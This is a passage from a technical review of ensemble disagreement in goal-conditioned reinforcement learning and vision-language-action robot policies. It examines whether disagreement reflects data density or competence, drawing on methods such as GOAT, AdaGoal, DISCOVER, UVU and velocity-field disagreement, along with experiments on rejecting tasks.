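The gain may not require disagreement between value functions. A version of GOAT that instead estimates novelty by random network distillation scored 66.0%, compared with 62.1% for WGCSL, the earlier method that GOAT extends. In random network distillation, one network is trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and it makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. This novelty score is unrelated to the agent's competence but provided much of the same benefit, which is mild evidence that the benefit comes from finding scarce data.

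Two cautious methods did much worse on the same unseen tasks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that are not in the data, scored 46.5%, and Ghasemipour and colleagues' cautious ensemble scored 43.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism can inhibit generalisation. However, they built both methods on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and DDPG with relabelling but no pessimism scored only 23.7%. Adding pessimism therefore roughly doubled its success. The comparison with GOAT mixes the effect of pessimism with the difference between imitation and DDPG.

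A test that varied only the amount of caution provides better evidence. Subtracting seven standard deviations from the ensemble's mean instead of five raised success on familiar tasks from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered it on unseen tasks from 43.1% to 39.4%. Too much caution seems to keep the agent from reaching some goals it otherwise could, although going from one standard deviation to five had helped on both groups of tasks.

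GOAT uses disagreement to learn more from uncertain examples, all of which come from the training data. It never uses disagreement as an alarm to refuse a goal, so at test time the agent acts even when the goal is unseen. Nobody measured whether disagreement was higher on the 17 unseen tasks than on the nine familiar ones, so the 67.9% measures generalisation and is not direct evidence about detection.

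A more recent test suggests that sparse training data do not always produce disagreement. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* fitted ten-member ensembles to a simple curve with clusters of training points separated by gaps, and the members' disagreement collapsed in the gaps. If a delivery robot had many training goals in the west and east wings and none in between, its ensemble members could likewise agree about the middle of the building because they all interpolate in much the same way.

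The same paper tested value functions on a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright. It labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how often a policy visited them, then measured how well uncertainty separated the two groups (by AUROC) and how closely it followed the actual error in the value estimates. A training method that kept the reward separate from the random component used to represent uncertainty did better on both measures than ordinary learning from the network's own predictions. The task has no goal input, so the result applies to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy, but it is a reason to check an ensemble before treating its disagreement as a measure of density.

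### Practising at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues start from the competence reading. Their method, value disagreement sampling, chooses practice goals in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of candidate goals uniformly from the whole goal space.
2. Select one candidate with probability proportional to the disagreement of three value functions, measured from the starting state.
3. Let the agent attempt that goal, and store the trip.
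4. Update each value function on its own random batches of stored experience, some of it relabelled.

If three candidates have disagreements of 0.24, 0.05 and 0.01, for example, the method selects them with probabilities of 80%, 17% and 3%.

The group tested this on 13 tasks with simulated robot arms and hands, three mazes, and two tasks in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. On most of the arm, hand and maze tasks, the method learned from less experience than the alternatives, including uniform goal selection. On the two walking tasks, it also beat a method that trains a separate generator of moderately difficult goals. These results show that disagreement is useful for selecting practice goals, but they are a lenient test of what it measures, since a curriculum can work well as long as it avoids wasting most attempts. An ensemble of ten value functions did no better than one of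 three, and the group remarks that the method does not seem to need very accurate estimates of uncertainty.

The evidence for the competence reading comes mostly from maps of two mazes. Early in training, the chance of selecting a goal was close to uniform across the maze because the networks still had random starting weights. Later, disagreement was highest in a band along the boundary of the area the agent could reach, which moved outwards as the agent improved. The group attributes this to random exploratory actions, which sometimes carry the agent onto goals just beyond those it has mastered. Results for those goals are mixed, so the value estimates vary more, which is the p(1 − p) effect from the table of averages.

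Beyond the boundary, the maps fit the group's statement that members will confidently assign low values to goals that are too hard. If disagreement depended only on how often the agent had visited a place, it should be even higher there, since the agent has never been that far. But the agent can still have training data about places it has never visited. The method draws candidate goals from the whole maze and selects almost uniformly early on, so the agent must have attempted many distant goals and failed. About one example keeps its original goal for every four relabelled in a training batch, so the value functions were trained on these failures and had plenty of data showing that the distant goals earned no reward.

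The third maze would have been a useful test because walls seal off its central area. The paper reports how fast agents learned in this maze, but it shows disagreement maps only for the other two.

### AdaGoal: separate estimates of distance and error

A single disagreement score combines how hard a goal seems with how uncertain that judgement is. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, keep the two apart. Their method, AdaGoal, maintains an optimistic estimate D(g) of the number of steps from the start to goal *g*, and an upper bound E(g) on the error of that estimate. It then selects

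g = argmax E(g), subject to D(g) ≤ L,

where L is the greatest distance the user cares about. In other words, AdaGoal practises the goal whose distance is least certain among those that might still be within range.

At the start, E(g) has its maximum value for every goal except the starting state, as a novelty detector should when the agent has tried no other goals. The distance estimates start low and rise as the agent gathers experience, most of all for goals it struggles to reach. The estimate for a goal the agent cannot reach eventually exceeds L, and the goal drops out. The goal's error bound also shrinks as the agent becomes confident that the goal is out of range.

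The group ran AdaGoal in a small grid with two rooms, setting L to 40 steps. The agent could enter the second room only from the starting square, with a probability of 0.001 per move. Over 1,000 episodes, AdaGoal learned to ignore the second room and concentrated on the squares of the first room furthest from the start. The group also proves that AdaGoal needs close to the minimum possible number of steps for grids like this, but the proof depends on error bounds that hold with high probability, and an ensemble's standard deviation isn't guaranteed to provide such a bound.

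For neural networks, the group replaces E(g) with ensemble disagreement and drops the distance limit, which turns AdaGoal into value disagreement sampling. In an experiment that bears on hopeless goals, they used two tasks where a robot arm moves a block on a table, and widened the range of practice goals in each horizontal direction, tenfold in one task and fivefold in the other. They still tested on the original range, which contained only about 1% and 4% of goals drawn uniformly from the widened ranges. Agents that selected goals by disagreement learned faster than those that selected uniformly, and the advantage was especially clear with the widened ranges.

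The group interprets disagreement as letting the agent discard goals it cannot reach. This is plausible, and it supports the idea that ensemble members come to agree about unreachable goals. But the group measured success on the test goals and did not report disagreement for goals inside and outside the reachable range. The agent could also attempt the unreachable goals throughout training, so the experiment does not show how members would score an unreachable goal that was left out of training.

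### DISCOVER: choosing among achieved goals

DISCOVER addresses a slightly different problem. The agent has one difficult target, g*, and needs easier practice goals that lead towards it. From the goals it has already achieved, DISCOVER selects the one that maximises

α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)],

where s₀ is the starting state, V is the mean of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. V(s₀, g) favours practice goals that the agent can reach, σ(s₀, g) favours those it is uncertain about, and the second bracket favours those that seem close to the target.

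The experiments used six critics and a simpler score. Diaz-Bone and colleagues set β to 1 and replaced σ(g, g*) with σ(s₀, g), which reduces the formula to

αV(s₀, g) + (1 − α)V(g, g*) + σ(s₀, g).

Suppose α is 0.1 and each value is the number of steps with a minus sign. One practice goal is 10 steps from the start and 60 from the target, with a disagreement of 1, so it scores −1 − 54 + 1 = −54. Another is 30 steps from the start and 35 from the target, with a disagreement of 4, so it scores −3 − 31.5 + 4 = −30.5. DISCOVER picks the second goal, mainly because it is closer to the target. If the second goal's disagreement were also 1, its score would drop to −33.5, still higher than the first goal's.

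This worked well for exploration. DISCOVER reached targets in mazes with up to six dimensions, while undirected methods failed in mazes with more than three. Those methods included one that picks achieved goals with the lowest estimated density and one that uses only the first bracket of DISCOVER's formula. Since both failed, the comparison provides little evidence about whether density or disagreement is the better signal.

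The DISCOVER paper uses both readings of disagreement. It mainly explains large uncertainty as a sign that the agent does not reliably reach the goal, but its explanation of why ensembles work refers to how often the members have trained on an example. Its maps don't show which reading is correct. In them, σ(s₀, g) rises towards the border of the area the agent has reached, where data are scarce and success is also unreliable. The two readings lead to different predictions beyond that border, but the maps cover only regions with achieved goals.

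DISCOVER does evaluate one goal that the agent has not yet achieved, the target. The group varied the weight on σ(g, g*), the disagreement about getting from a practice goal to the target, and dropped the term because no setting helped significantly. The critics may have disagreed about the target by similar amounts from every practice goal, in which case the term would hardly change the ranking of practice goals. The paper does not report whether they did, and the result shows only that the term was not useful for choosing practice goals.

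### Whether the agent has tried and failed

The results may conflict because ensemble members agree about a hopeless goal if training included failed attempts at it, but disagree about an equally hopeless goal if training never included it. This is an inference from the four methods above, and none of their experiments tests it directly.

The way these agents were trained is consistent with this explanation. In most of its tasks, GOAT relabelled every training example with a goal that the same trip later reached, so its networks never trained on a goal that a trip had failed to reach. Its map looks like a map of data density. Value disagreement sampling and AdaGoal's neural version chose practice goals from the whole goal space and kept some failed trips labelled with their original goals, and their results fit the competence reading. DISCOVER commanded only achieved goals but kept the original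 goal in 30% of its training examples, so it had failures to learn from near the border of what it had achieved, and probably few far beyond it.

The methods also differ in other ways that might contribute. For example, GOAT learned from a fixed dataset, while the others gathered their own experience.

If the explanation is right, disagreement and mean value should depend on training history roughly as follows.

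| Training history of the goal | Expected disagreement | Expected mean value |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, nearly all successful | Low | High |
| Many attempts with mixed results | Moderate or high | Intermediate |
| Many attempts, none successful | Low | Low |
| No attempts at this goal or any like it | High | Unpredictable |
| No attempts at this goal, many failures at similar ones | Probably low | Probably low |

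In the earlier example with five critics, disagreement on the hopeless goal was only 0.007. On this account, the agent must have tried that goal, or the networks must have treated it as similar to goals the agent had tried.

The last row matters because networks generalise. A robot that has failed a thousand times to pass through locked doors may assign low and consistent values to every goal behind a locked door, even one it has never tried. Disagreement would miss such a goal, but its low mean value would still be a warning. A new goal that resembles many easy ones is more dangerous because the members may agree on a high value, like the five critics that were all wrong about a goal.

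An engineer's choice of practice goals affects what the alarm can detect. Training on a wide range of goals, including some unreachable ones, should teach the members to agree about the unreachable ones, so the engineer would also need the separate check for low values. Training only on relabelled goals preserves more of the disagreement outside the familiar range, but gives the members little direct evidence of which goals are impossible.

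### Which unfamiliar goals disagreement can identify

Disagreement has the best chance of separating a new goal from one the agent has mastered. For this to work, the new goal must be unlike the agent's past failures, and the ensemble members must not all interpolate or extrapolate to it in the same way. GOAT's map suggests that this can work in a simple task. None of the four papers reports how often an alarm based on disagreement would catch such goals or how many false alarms it would raise.

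Separating a new goal from an unmastered one is much harder, because both can produce high disagreement. The table of averages suggests it may be possible, since the desk behind the narrow doorway, with 60 successes in 500 attempts, would have a disagreement of only about 0.015. The high disagreement at the edge of competence in the maze maps may be partly temporary, because those maps show an agent in the middle of training, when its policy was still changing and it had made few attempts at its newest goals. An alarm normally runs after training, when the ensemble members may agree on an estimate for the desk, but no published map from these methods shows whether they do. It would be simpler to keep a log of the goals the agent has attempted. If a goal has a high score, it is probably unmastered when the log has five hundred attempts near it and probably new when the log has none.

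There is less evidence about new pairings of start and goal. Each value function in the ensemble takes both the state and the goal as input, so the members could in principle disagree about going from the west wing to the east wing while agreeing about each half of the route. But Zhang and colleagues and Diaz-Bone and colleagues always measure disagreement from the starting state when they choose a goal, and GOAT's map uses a single starting point. Some of GOAT's test tasks change the object's starting position, but the paper reports success rates for them, not disagreement scores.

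An ambiguous goal, such as the picture of the blue mat in its new corner, may produce no disagreement because every ensemble member may have learned the same interpretation. Researchers test this case directly using false shortcuts, which are features that predict reward during training but not afterwards.

### An experiment to decide between the readings

An experiment could separate density from competence by varying the number of attempts at each goal independently of the success rate. For example, a maze could have two sealed rooms at the same distance from the start. During training, the agent would receive goals in only one room, and its failed attempts would stay in the data under their original goals. On the competence reading, disagreement should be low for goals in both rooms, because the agent can reach neither. On the density reading, it should be low for goals in the room used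 in training and high for goals in the other. Swapping the rooms between runs would rule out effects of their position.

The reachable part of the maze could have doorways of different widths, chosen so that the agent gets through on about 5%, 50% or 95% of attempts. With equal numbers of attempts at each doorway, the density reading predicts roughly equal disagreement, while the competence reading predicts a peak at 50%. For other doorways with equal success rates but 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts, the density reading predicts that disagreement will fall as attempts increase.

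Researchers would need to repeat this with many independently trained ensembles and measure disagreement during and after training. The most informative single number for an alarm would be the AUROC for separating goals in the withheld room from goals behind the 50% doorway. If it were close to 0.5 after training, the disagreement score could not distinguish a goal the agent had never seen from one that needed more practice.

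## Value ensembles tested on false shortcuts and on rejecting tasks

When an agent is choosing what to practise, a wrong value estimate wastes a few attempts. Errors do more harm when a planner builds a route from value estimates, or when an agent uses them to decide which tasks to reject. Researchers have tested value ensembles for both of these latter uses.

### How a false distance becomes a wormhole

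Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) combined a goal-conditioned agent with a route planner in *Search on the Replay Buffer*. The agent reached nearby goals well but often failed at distant ones, so the planner broke long trips into short ones.

The planner gets its distances from the value function. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step, without discounting, until it reaches the goal. If the shortest route takes 12 steps, the best possible total is −12, so the distance is simply

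d(s, g) = −V(s, g).

The planner takes 1,000 observations from the agent's recorded experience and treats each one as a point in a graph. It links one point to another if the predicted distance between them is below a cut-off of three steps. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path from the current state to the goal, and the agent heads for the first point on that path.

A graph of 1,000 points requires about a million distance estimates, one for each ordered pair, and many of those pairs never occurred together in training. Suppose the west and east wings of the delivery robot's building are 30 steps apart, but the value function puts one western square 2 steps from one eastern square. Any route through that pair looks 28 steps shorter than it is, so the planner will choose it. The group calls such an error a wormhole, because the plan requires the agent to teleport.

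Overestimating a distance does much less harm than underestimating it, since the planner can usually route around a link that looks too long. Searching for the shortest path therefore selects underestimates. Even if only one pair in 100,000 had a falsely short distance, the graph would contain about ten false shortcuts, or "wormholes".

### Local and global errors

A wormhole is an extreme case of estimation error in a learned value function. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, trained value functions on 200,000 recorded steps from each of four simulated environments. They looked for false peaks, which are states with a higher value than any other state one step away but a lower value than some state elsewhere. They prove that a perfect goal-conditioned value function has no false peaks, so every one is an estimation error.

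Suppose the robot stands five steps from its goal. With γ = 0.9, the true values of the robot's square and the next two are 0.59, 0.66 and 0.73. If the network estimates them as 0.62, 0.60 and 0.73, a robot that looks one step ahead will stay where it is, because the next square has a lower estimate. A robot that looks two steps ahead will keep going, because it reaches the square estimated at 0.73.

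This is a local error, and far from the goal even a small mistake in the estimated values can cause one. The true values at 30 and 29 steps from the goal are 0.042 and 0.047, so a mistake of 0.005 is enough to hide the difference. Bagatella and Martius show that a planner with an accurate model of the environment can escape a false peak if it looks far enough ahead to find a higher value.

Global errors extend beyond the planner's horizon. In one large maze, the learned values for a goal had a "bleeding" effect across the map and formed wide hills along the correct route. This may happen because the network treats two squares on opposite sides of a wall as similar when their coordinates are close. Errors may also accumulate because the value of a distant goal depends on a long chain of the network's own estimates.

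To correct global errors, Bagatella and Martius replace each long-range estimate with a chain of short-range ones, which are generally more accurate. For instance, two hops with a value of 0.66 each multiply to 0.43, the correct value for eight steps. Chaining estimates raised success considerably in the two environments with long tasks, where looking ahead was not enough.

But a wormhole is a long distance that the network estimates as short, so it can enter the chain as if it were a reliable local estimate. The method also removes weak links only as long as the start and the goal stay connected, so it will produce a route even to a goal the agent cannot reach.

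Ordinary accuracy checks can miss errors about a particular goal. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a planner in a grid of four rooms. Each training episode ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started from the goal square. The learned model misplaced that square by 10.5 cells, compared with about 0.005 cells elsewhere, and the planner never succeeded. Letting the data-collecting agent walk through the goal raised success to 100%, while the usual accuracy scores stayed the same.

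### What three critics added

Eysenbach and colleagues tried to remove wormholes with an ensemble of three critics. The critics shared no weights but trained on the same data, so they were a deep ensemble rather than a true bootstrapped one.

The main test used simulated 3D houses. The agent saw a panorama of four small images, received a second panorama as its goal, and moved north, south, east or west. It succeeded if it got within a metre of the goal. In training, 80% of its goals were at most four steps away, which left many pairs of distant locations with little or no data. At test time the full method reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success rate of earlier methods fell quickly with distance.

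The ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% over a single critic on goals at least ten steps away. The group had predicted the largest benefit for distant goals, since a long route gives the planner more chances to use a wormhole. The ensemble mattered less than having each critic predict a probability for every distance, with a final category for all distances above a limit. Without that component, the agent did worse than one acting at random.

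According to an appendix, averaging the three predicted distances worked as well as taking the largest, the most pessimistic choice. The cut-off of three steps helps to explain this, because a single prediction of 9 or more is enough to remove a link by averaging. For example, if the critics predict 2, 18 and 19 steps between the two squares in opposite wings, the average is 13 and the largest is 19, so either rule removes the link.

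The gain may therefore come from cancelling individual errors rather than from flagging unreliable goals. The standard deviation in this example is 7.8, so a check for disagreement would probably have detected the wormhole too, but the planner never measures disagreement. It also never rejects a goal, and if it finds no path, it sends the agent straight towards the goal.

The same appendix reports a failure that matters for any ensemble-based detector. To speed up training, the group let the critics share their convolutional layers, the early layers that process images. The predicted distances became highly correlated, and the wormholes came back. If, for example, the critics predict 2, 2 and 2.5 steps for the distant pair, taking either the average or the maximum keeps the false link, and the standard deviation is only 0.24. The appendix gives no success rates for this version, so the size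 of the effect is unclear.

If the agent had refused every unfamiliar goal, it would have given up many goals that it could reach by planning. After training in 100 houses, it collected 1,000 observations in each of 22 new houses and used them to build a graph. It then reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away and 40% of goals twenty steps away. Without the planner, it reached fewer than 20% of goals at ten steps and almost none at twenty.

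### A single-network substitute for an ensemble

Zanger and colleagues wanted the information in an ensemble's spread without having to train many value functions. Their method, universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), adapts random network distillation, the novelty score that GOAT's designers tried as an alternative to disagreement.

The method starts with a fixed network F, whose weights are random and never change. A second network U then tries to learn F as if it were a value function. To make this possible, the training program invents a reward for each recorded step:

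r = F(s, a, g) − γF(s′, a′, g),

where a′ is the action that the agent's policy would take next. Under this reward, F is a correct value function by construction. The network U learns from the invented rewards and its own predictions, and the uncertainty score is half the squared difference between U and F.

If the data cover the route that the policy would take, U can recover F and the score falls to zero. If the route leaves the data, part of the difference remains. In the earlier corridor example, suppose F gives the right turn at C a value of 0.8 and U starts at 0.1. No recorded trip makes that turn, so nothing corrects U there and the gap stays at 0.7. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.63 for the step from B to C and 0.57 for the step from A to B. The warning therefore also reaches earlier steps, as it does in an ensemble with independent targets.

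Zanger and colleagues prove that this resemblance is exact for infinitely wide networks. Averaged over random starting weights, the score equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. They also prove that, for such a network with M output heads, the average score has the same distribution as the variance measured with M + 1 separate value functions. Their experiments used 512 heads, so in theory one network measures disagreement as steadily as 513 separate ones.

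The heads share their hidden layers, but in the infinite-width theory they remain independent because training doesn't change the features those layers compute. The shared convolutional layers that brought the wormholes back in the house experiments did learn from the data, which is probably why the critics' errors became correlated. The group notes that its theory leaves out such feature learning. The theory also assumes a fixed dataset, fixed policies, and training without several of the usual shortcuts.

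Even if the equivalence held perfectly in practice, UVU would miss goals for which all the ensemble's members agree on a wrong value.

### Rejecting four tasks out of six

Zanger and colleagues tested their method on an agent that does refuse tasks. The agent moves around a small grid with four doors of different colours, and its goal is one of six colours. Each time it opens the correct door, it earns a reward of 1 and moves to a random place. The return is the number of times it opens the correct door in a 50-step episode.

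All agents learned from a fixed, deliberately flawed dataset. The agent that collected the data acted competently when the target door was in the south or west wall, but followed a random network when the door was in the north or east wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent had to reject four of the six colours and then received one of the other two. Every method except the random baseline rejected the tasks with the highest uncertainty.

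The table shows average returns for three of the six maximum grid sizes.

| Method of rejecting tasks | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| The same, corrected for untried actions | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |

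On the largest grids, an ensemble of three achieved about 40% of the improvement over random rejection that an ensemble of 35 achieved, and an ensemble of 15 achieved about 86%. Small ensembles measure disagreement noisily, so they should rank tasks incorrectly more often. Most of the gain from larger ensembles seems to come from better rejection rather than better actions on accepted tasks, because UVU chooses its actions with a single value function and did about as well as the ensemble of 35.

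Random network distillation did worse than random choice until the group corrected it. During training, the standard version adds a novelty bonus only to steps in the dataset, so the score never reflects actions missing from the data. The corrected version adds the candidate action's novelty directly to its estimate of future novelty.

This is the clearest evidence so far that disagreement among goal-conditioned value functions can guide an agent's decisions about which tasks to refuse. Each ensemble member learned from independent targets and included a fixed random function, known as a random prior.

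But none of the goals was new, since all six colours appeared in training. The dataset also contained most combinations of grid and target door, but it often lacked a good route to the door. The score therefore had to detect that the agent's improved policy would leave the recorded routes. A check for familiar pairs of grid and colour would often have missed this.

The agent could also face a colour that matched none of the four doors. The data-collecting agent had received only achievable tasks, so the dataset should contain no attempts at a missing colour. If each wall held one door, two colours would be impossible, two would have poor data and two would have good data, so four would be the right number to reject. The group reports returns rather than which colours each method rejected, so the results don't show how well the methods detected impossible tasks as opposed to poorly covered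 ones. Because the number of rejections was fixed, the experiment also gives no false-alarm rate.

### Direct tests of refusal are scarce

Few researchers have withheld goals from an agent's training and then measured how often a value ensemble leads the agent to reject them. The closest example may be *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), a planner for a robot arm. A language model proposed sequences drawn from four skills (pick, place, pull and push), and eight value functions estimated each skill's probability of success.

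The language model sometimes proposed skills that made no sense, such as picking up the table or placing a dish that the robot wasn't holding. Picking up the table resembles a new goal. Placing the dish resembles a new pairing of state and goal, because it is impossible only in the current state. Some of these skills received falsely high values, so the planner could select them. The group therefore rejected any skill for which the variance of the eight value estimates reached a threshold between 0.06 and 0.12.

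These are high thresholds for values between 0 and 1. If seven members estimate 0 and one estimates 1, the variance is 0.11 (dividing by eight). That exceeds the threshold for rejecting a pick (0.10) but not a place (0.12).

To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues generated 100,000 invalid examples for each skill. The ensemble's variance on these was about ten times as high as on the training data. It was high at both low and high average estimates, which is encouraging because an average near 1 would otherwise make an invalid skill look safe. However, the comparison used the members' own training examples, on which they should agree unusually closely. Lin and colleagues also knew what kind of invalid skill to expect when they chose the thresholds.

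The description of the filter doesn't include how often the filter missed invalid skills or rejected valid ones. The complete planner succeeded on 82% of tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners, but all the planners in the comparison used the filter, so this difference doesn't measure the filter's value. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) later added the filter to a different planner and found no significant improvement. That planner may have proposed few invalid skills for the filter to reject.

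Other recent work is related to the question but does not answer it. The variance-based detector in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* is designed to detect changes in the environment rather than in the goal. *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) describes a robot that must put down an object for another robot to collect. The value function greatly overestimated the value of a central drop-off area where the second robot had never trained and could not pick anything up. Weighting the values by uncertainty led the first robot to choose a different area. This single example shows how an uncertainty score can prevent a bad choice, but not how often it would.

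Some researchers train a separate network to recognise targets that an agent can't reach. Zhao and colleagues built an evaluator that predicts how many steps the agent will need to reach a target and rejects the target if the agent is unlikely to reach it in time. Half of the evaluator's training targets came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the program that proposes targets during planning. The last two groups include impossible targets, which ordinary relabelling leaves out. On new layouts of the sword-and-shield game, an agent with the evaluator pursued impossible targets less often and performed better. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) similarly trains a classifier to separate recorded states from artificially generated ones.

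These networks learn what to reject from examples, so they may fail to reject an impossible target unlike any of those examples. An ensemble could in principle do better, because its members can disagree about a goal even if nobody anticipated it. Testing this would require setting the disagreement threshold using only familiar goals, then measuring refusals on several kinds of goal absent from both training and calibration.

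## Disagreement among instruction-following robot policies

Most robots that follow instructions in English learn by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, and a policy learns which actions go with which camera images and instructions. These robots have no value function, so an ensemble consists of policies, and a detector has to compare their actions. Some tests on these robots change only the instruction, so they give more direct evidence about unfamiliar goals than most tests on value functions.

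### How the policies produce actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy joins two networks. The backbone is a vision-language model trained on images and text before any robot data. The action expert turns the backbone's output into movements. SmolVLA, the VLA in most of the experiments below, is small by current standards, with about 550 million parameters. It takes two camera images, the state of the robot's arm and an instruction, and outputs a chunk of the next 50 actions, each a list of seven numbers.

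People often demonstrate the same task in different ways, so the action expert needs to be able to produce several different chunks for one input. SmolVLA does this with a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk x₁ and a chunk of random noise x₀, and mixes them in proportions set by a number *s* between 0 and 1:

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁.

As *s* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, with velocity x₁ − x₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, *s* and the robot's observation. Many demonstrations could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns the average of their velocities. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted velocity in ten short steps to produce a chunk of actions.

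Starting both policies from the same noise helps with the pillar in the lobby, which some demonstrators pass on the left and others on the right. A well-trained policy maps about half of its noise samples to the left and half to the right. Two identical policies with separately drawn noise would therefore choose opposite sides about half of the time, and a detector that compared their final actions would report disagreement. If they start from the same noise, their velocities are equal at every step.

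### Comparing velocities

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, turned this comparison into a score called velocity-field disagreement. One member generates a chunk of actions. At each step along the way, the other members compute the velocity they would have followed from the same point, given the same images and instruction. Each member takes a turn at leading. For M members and N steps, the score for an observation *o* is

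u(o) = 1/[M(M − 1)N] · E[ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₛ κ(s) ‖vᵢ(xₛ⁽ⁱ⁾, o) − vⱼ(xₛ⁽ⁱ⁾, o)‖² ], with κ(s) = s/(1 − s).

Here vᵢ is member *i*'s velocity, xₛ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the point it has reached, and E is an average over several noise samples. With ten steps, the weight κ rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, and the last step carries almost half of the total weight.

The weights come from a derivation that links the score to mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier for policies that output probabilities. It has three steps:

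1. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between each member's policy and the ensemble's average policy.
2. The divergence from a member to an average of several policies is never larger than the average of its divergences to each of them. The average divergence between pairs of members is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information.
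3. For two flow-matching policies with velocities u¹ and u², the divergence equals ∫₀¹ κ(s) E‖u¹ − u²‖² ds.

The third step works because both policies start from the same noise distribution. Their divergence is zero at s = 0 and grows only where their velocities differ. The sum in the score approximates this integral.

The bound is approximate because it assumes ideal velocity fields, while the score uses trained networks and a few steps. The score also uses only two or three members to represent every network that would fit the data. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose one member's actions are close to −1 and the other's are close to 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With two equally weighted members, mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, but the divergence between these two is about 290 bits. The score is therefore useful for ranking situations but not for measuring uncertainty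 in bits.

### Detecting failures and choosing demonstrations

Training a vision-language-action model (VLA) from scratch several times would be extremely expensive. Römer and colleagues instead fine-tuned copies of one pretrained policy on the same data, shuffled differently for each copy. Most of their ensembles had only two members.

To detect failures, the program computes the score whenever the robot generates a new chunk, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. The group reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing would score 50%. Velocity-field disagreement averaged 72% balanced accuracy across a simulated pushing task, a simulated household benchmark and a real robot arm. The best alternative, a detector of unfamiliar observations,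 averaged 64%.

These averages combine quite different kinds of error. On the real arm, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background, the alarm caught 60% of failures and went off in 13% of successful runs. On the household benchmark, it caught 92% of failures but went off in 34% of successful runs. A robot that stopped in a third of its successful runs would be hard to use, although raising the threshold could reduce these false alarms.

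None of the failure tests changed the instruction. The household benchmark includes altered instructions, but the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs, and the group left them out because successes and failures were so unbalanced. The 72% result therefore applies to unfamiliar scenes and ordinary failures, not to unfamiliar goals.

In a separate test, the group wrote increasingly loose versions of ten instructions. For example, "put both moka pots on the stove" became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Of the scores they compared, velocity-field disagreement rose most consistently as success fell.

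The second use of the score is to decide which demonstrations to collect. The program averages the score over each task's possible starting scenes and draws tasks with probability proportional to that average raised to a power. The best power was 2.5, which makes a task with twice the disagreement of another nearly six times as likely to be drawn. The program then requests a demonstration from the task's highest-scoring starting scene. With SmolVLA, this method reached the same success rate as random selection with half as many demonstrations. On the real arm, 150 demonstrations brought average success to 47%, compared with 39% for random selection, the next best method. These are good results, but choosing demonstrations, like choosing practice goals, tolerates more error in the score than raising an alarm about a single instruction does.

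Any such alarm depends on how much the members have in common. They all start from the same pretrained policy, including its backbone, so they all begin with its errors in interpreting language. Römer and colleagues do not say whether fine-tuning changed the backbone's weights, but in one experiment they replaced the second member with a noisy copy of the policy. Adding noise only to the action expert gave a balanced accuracy of at most 62% on the real arm, while adding it to the backbone as well gave up to 68%. Some of the useful disagreement therefore seems to depend on differences in the backbone, and an ensemble whose members shared a frozen backbone might lose that disagreement.

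### A count of demonstrations does as well

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the study of SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a simulated arm. They used ensembles of two policies and three random seeds. They first trained the policies on 1,437 demonstrations of 33 tasks, only three of which belonged to LIBERO-10, then added demonstrations of randomly chosen LIBERO-10 tasks in rounds. They measured disagreement and success on all ten tasks before the first round and after the tenth.

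The rank correlation between disagreement on a task and the task's failure rate averaged 0.75 over the two measurements, close to the 0.71 that Römer and colleagues had reported. Keller and colleagues then tried scoring each task by 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of demonstrations of the task in the training data. This score doesn't use the policies, and its rank correlation with failure was 0.82.

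The difference between 0.75 and 0.82 is small compared with the variation between seeds. Still, the comparison shows that a score can do well on this test just by separating tasks that have training data from those that don't. A count could not replace the ensemble in practice, because somebody would first have to decide which task a new instruction belongs to.

The first measurement is the closest to a test of new goals. The policies had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and almost always failed at them, but they succeeded in 70–88% of runs on the other three. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.83 with failure at this point, so it tended to be higher for the new tasks. However, these tasks generally had new scenes as well as new instructions, and the result doesn't show whether the members disagreed about the scenes or the instructions.

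By the second measurement, every task had some demonstrations, and disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.82 with scarcity of demonstrations and 0.66 with failure. This result fits the density reading, in which disagreement reflects a lack of data, and provides the correlation that was missing for the GOAT map. It would also be expected if failed attempts make ensemble members agree about hopeless goals, because these policies learned only from demonstrations, with no failed attempts in their data.

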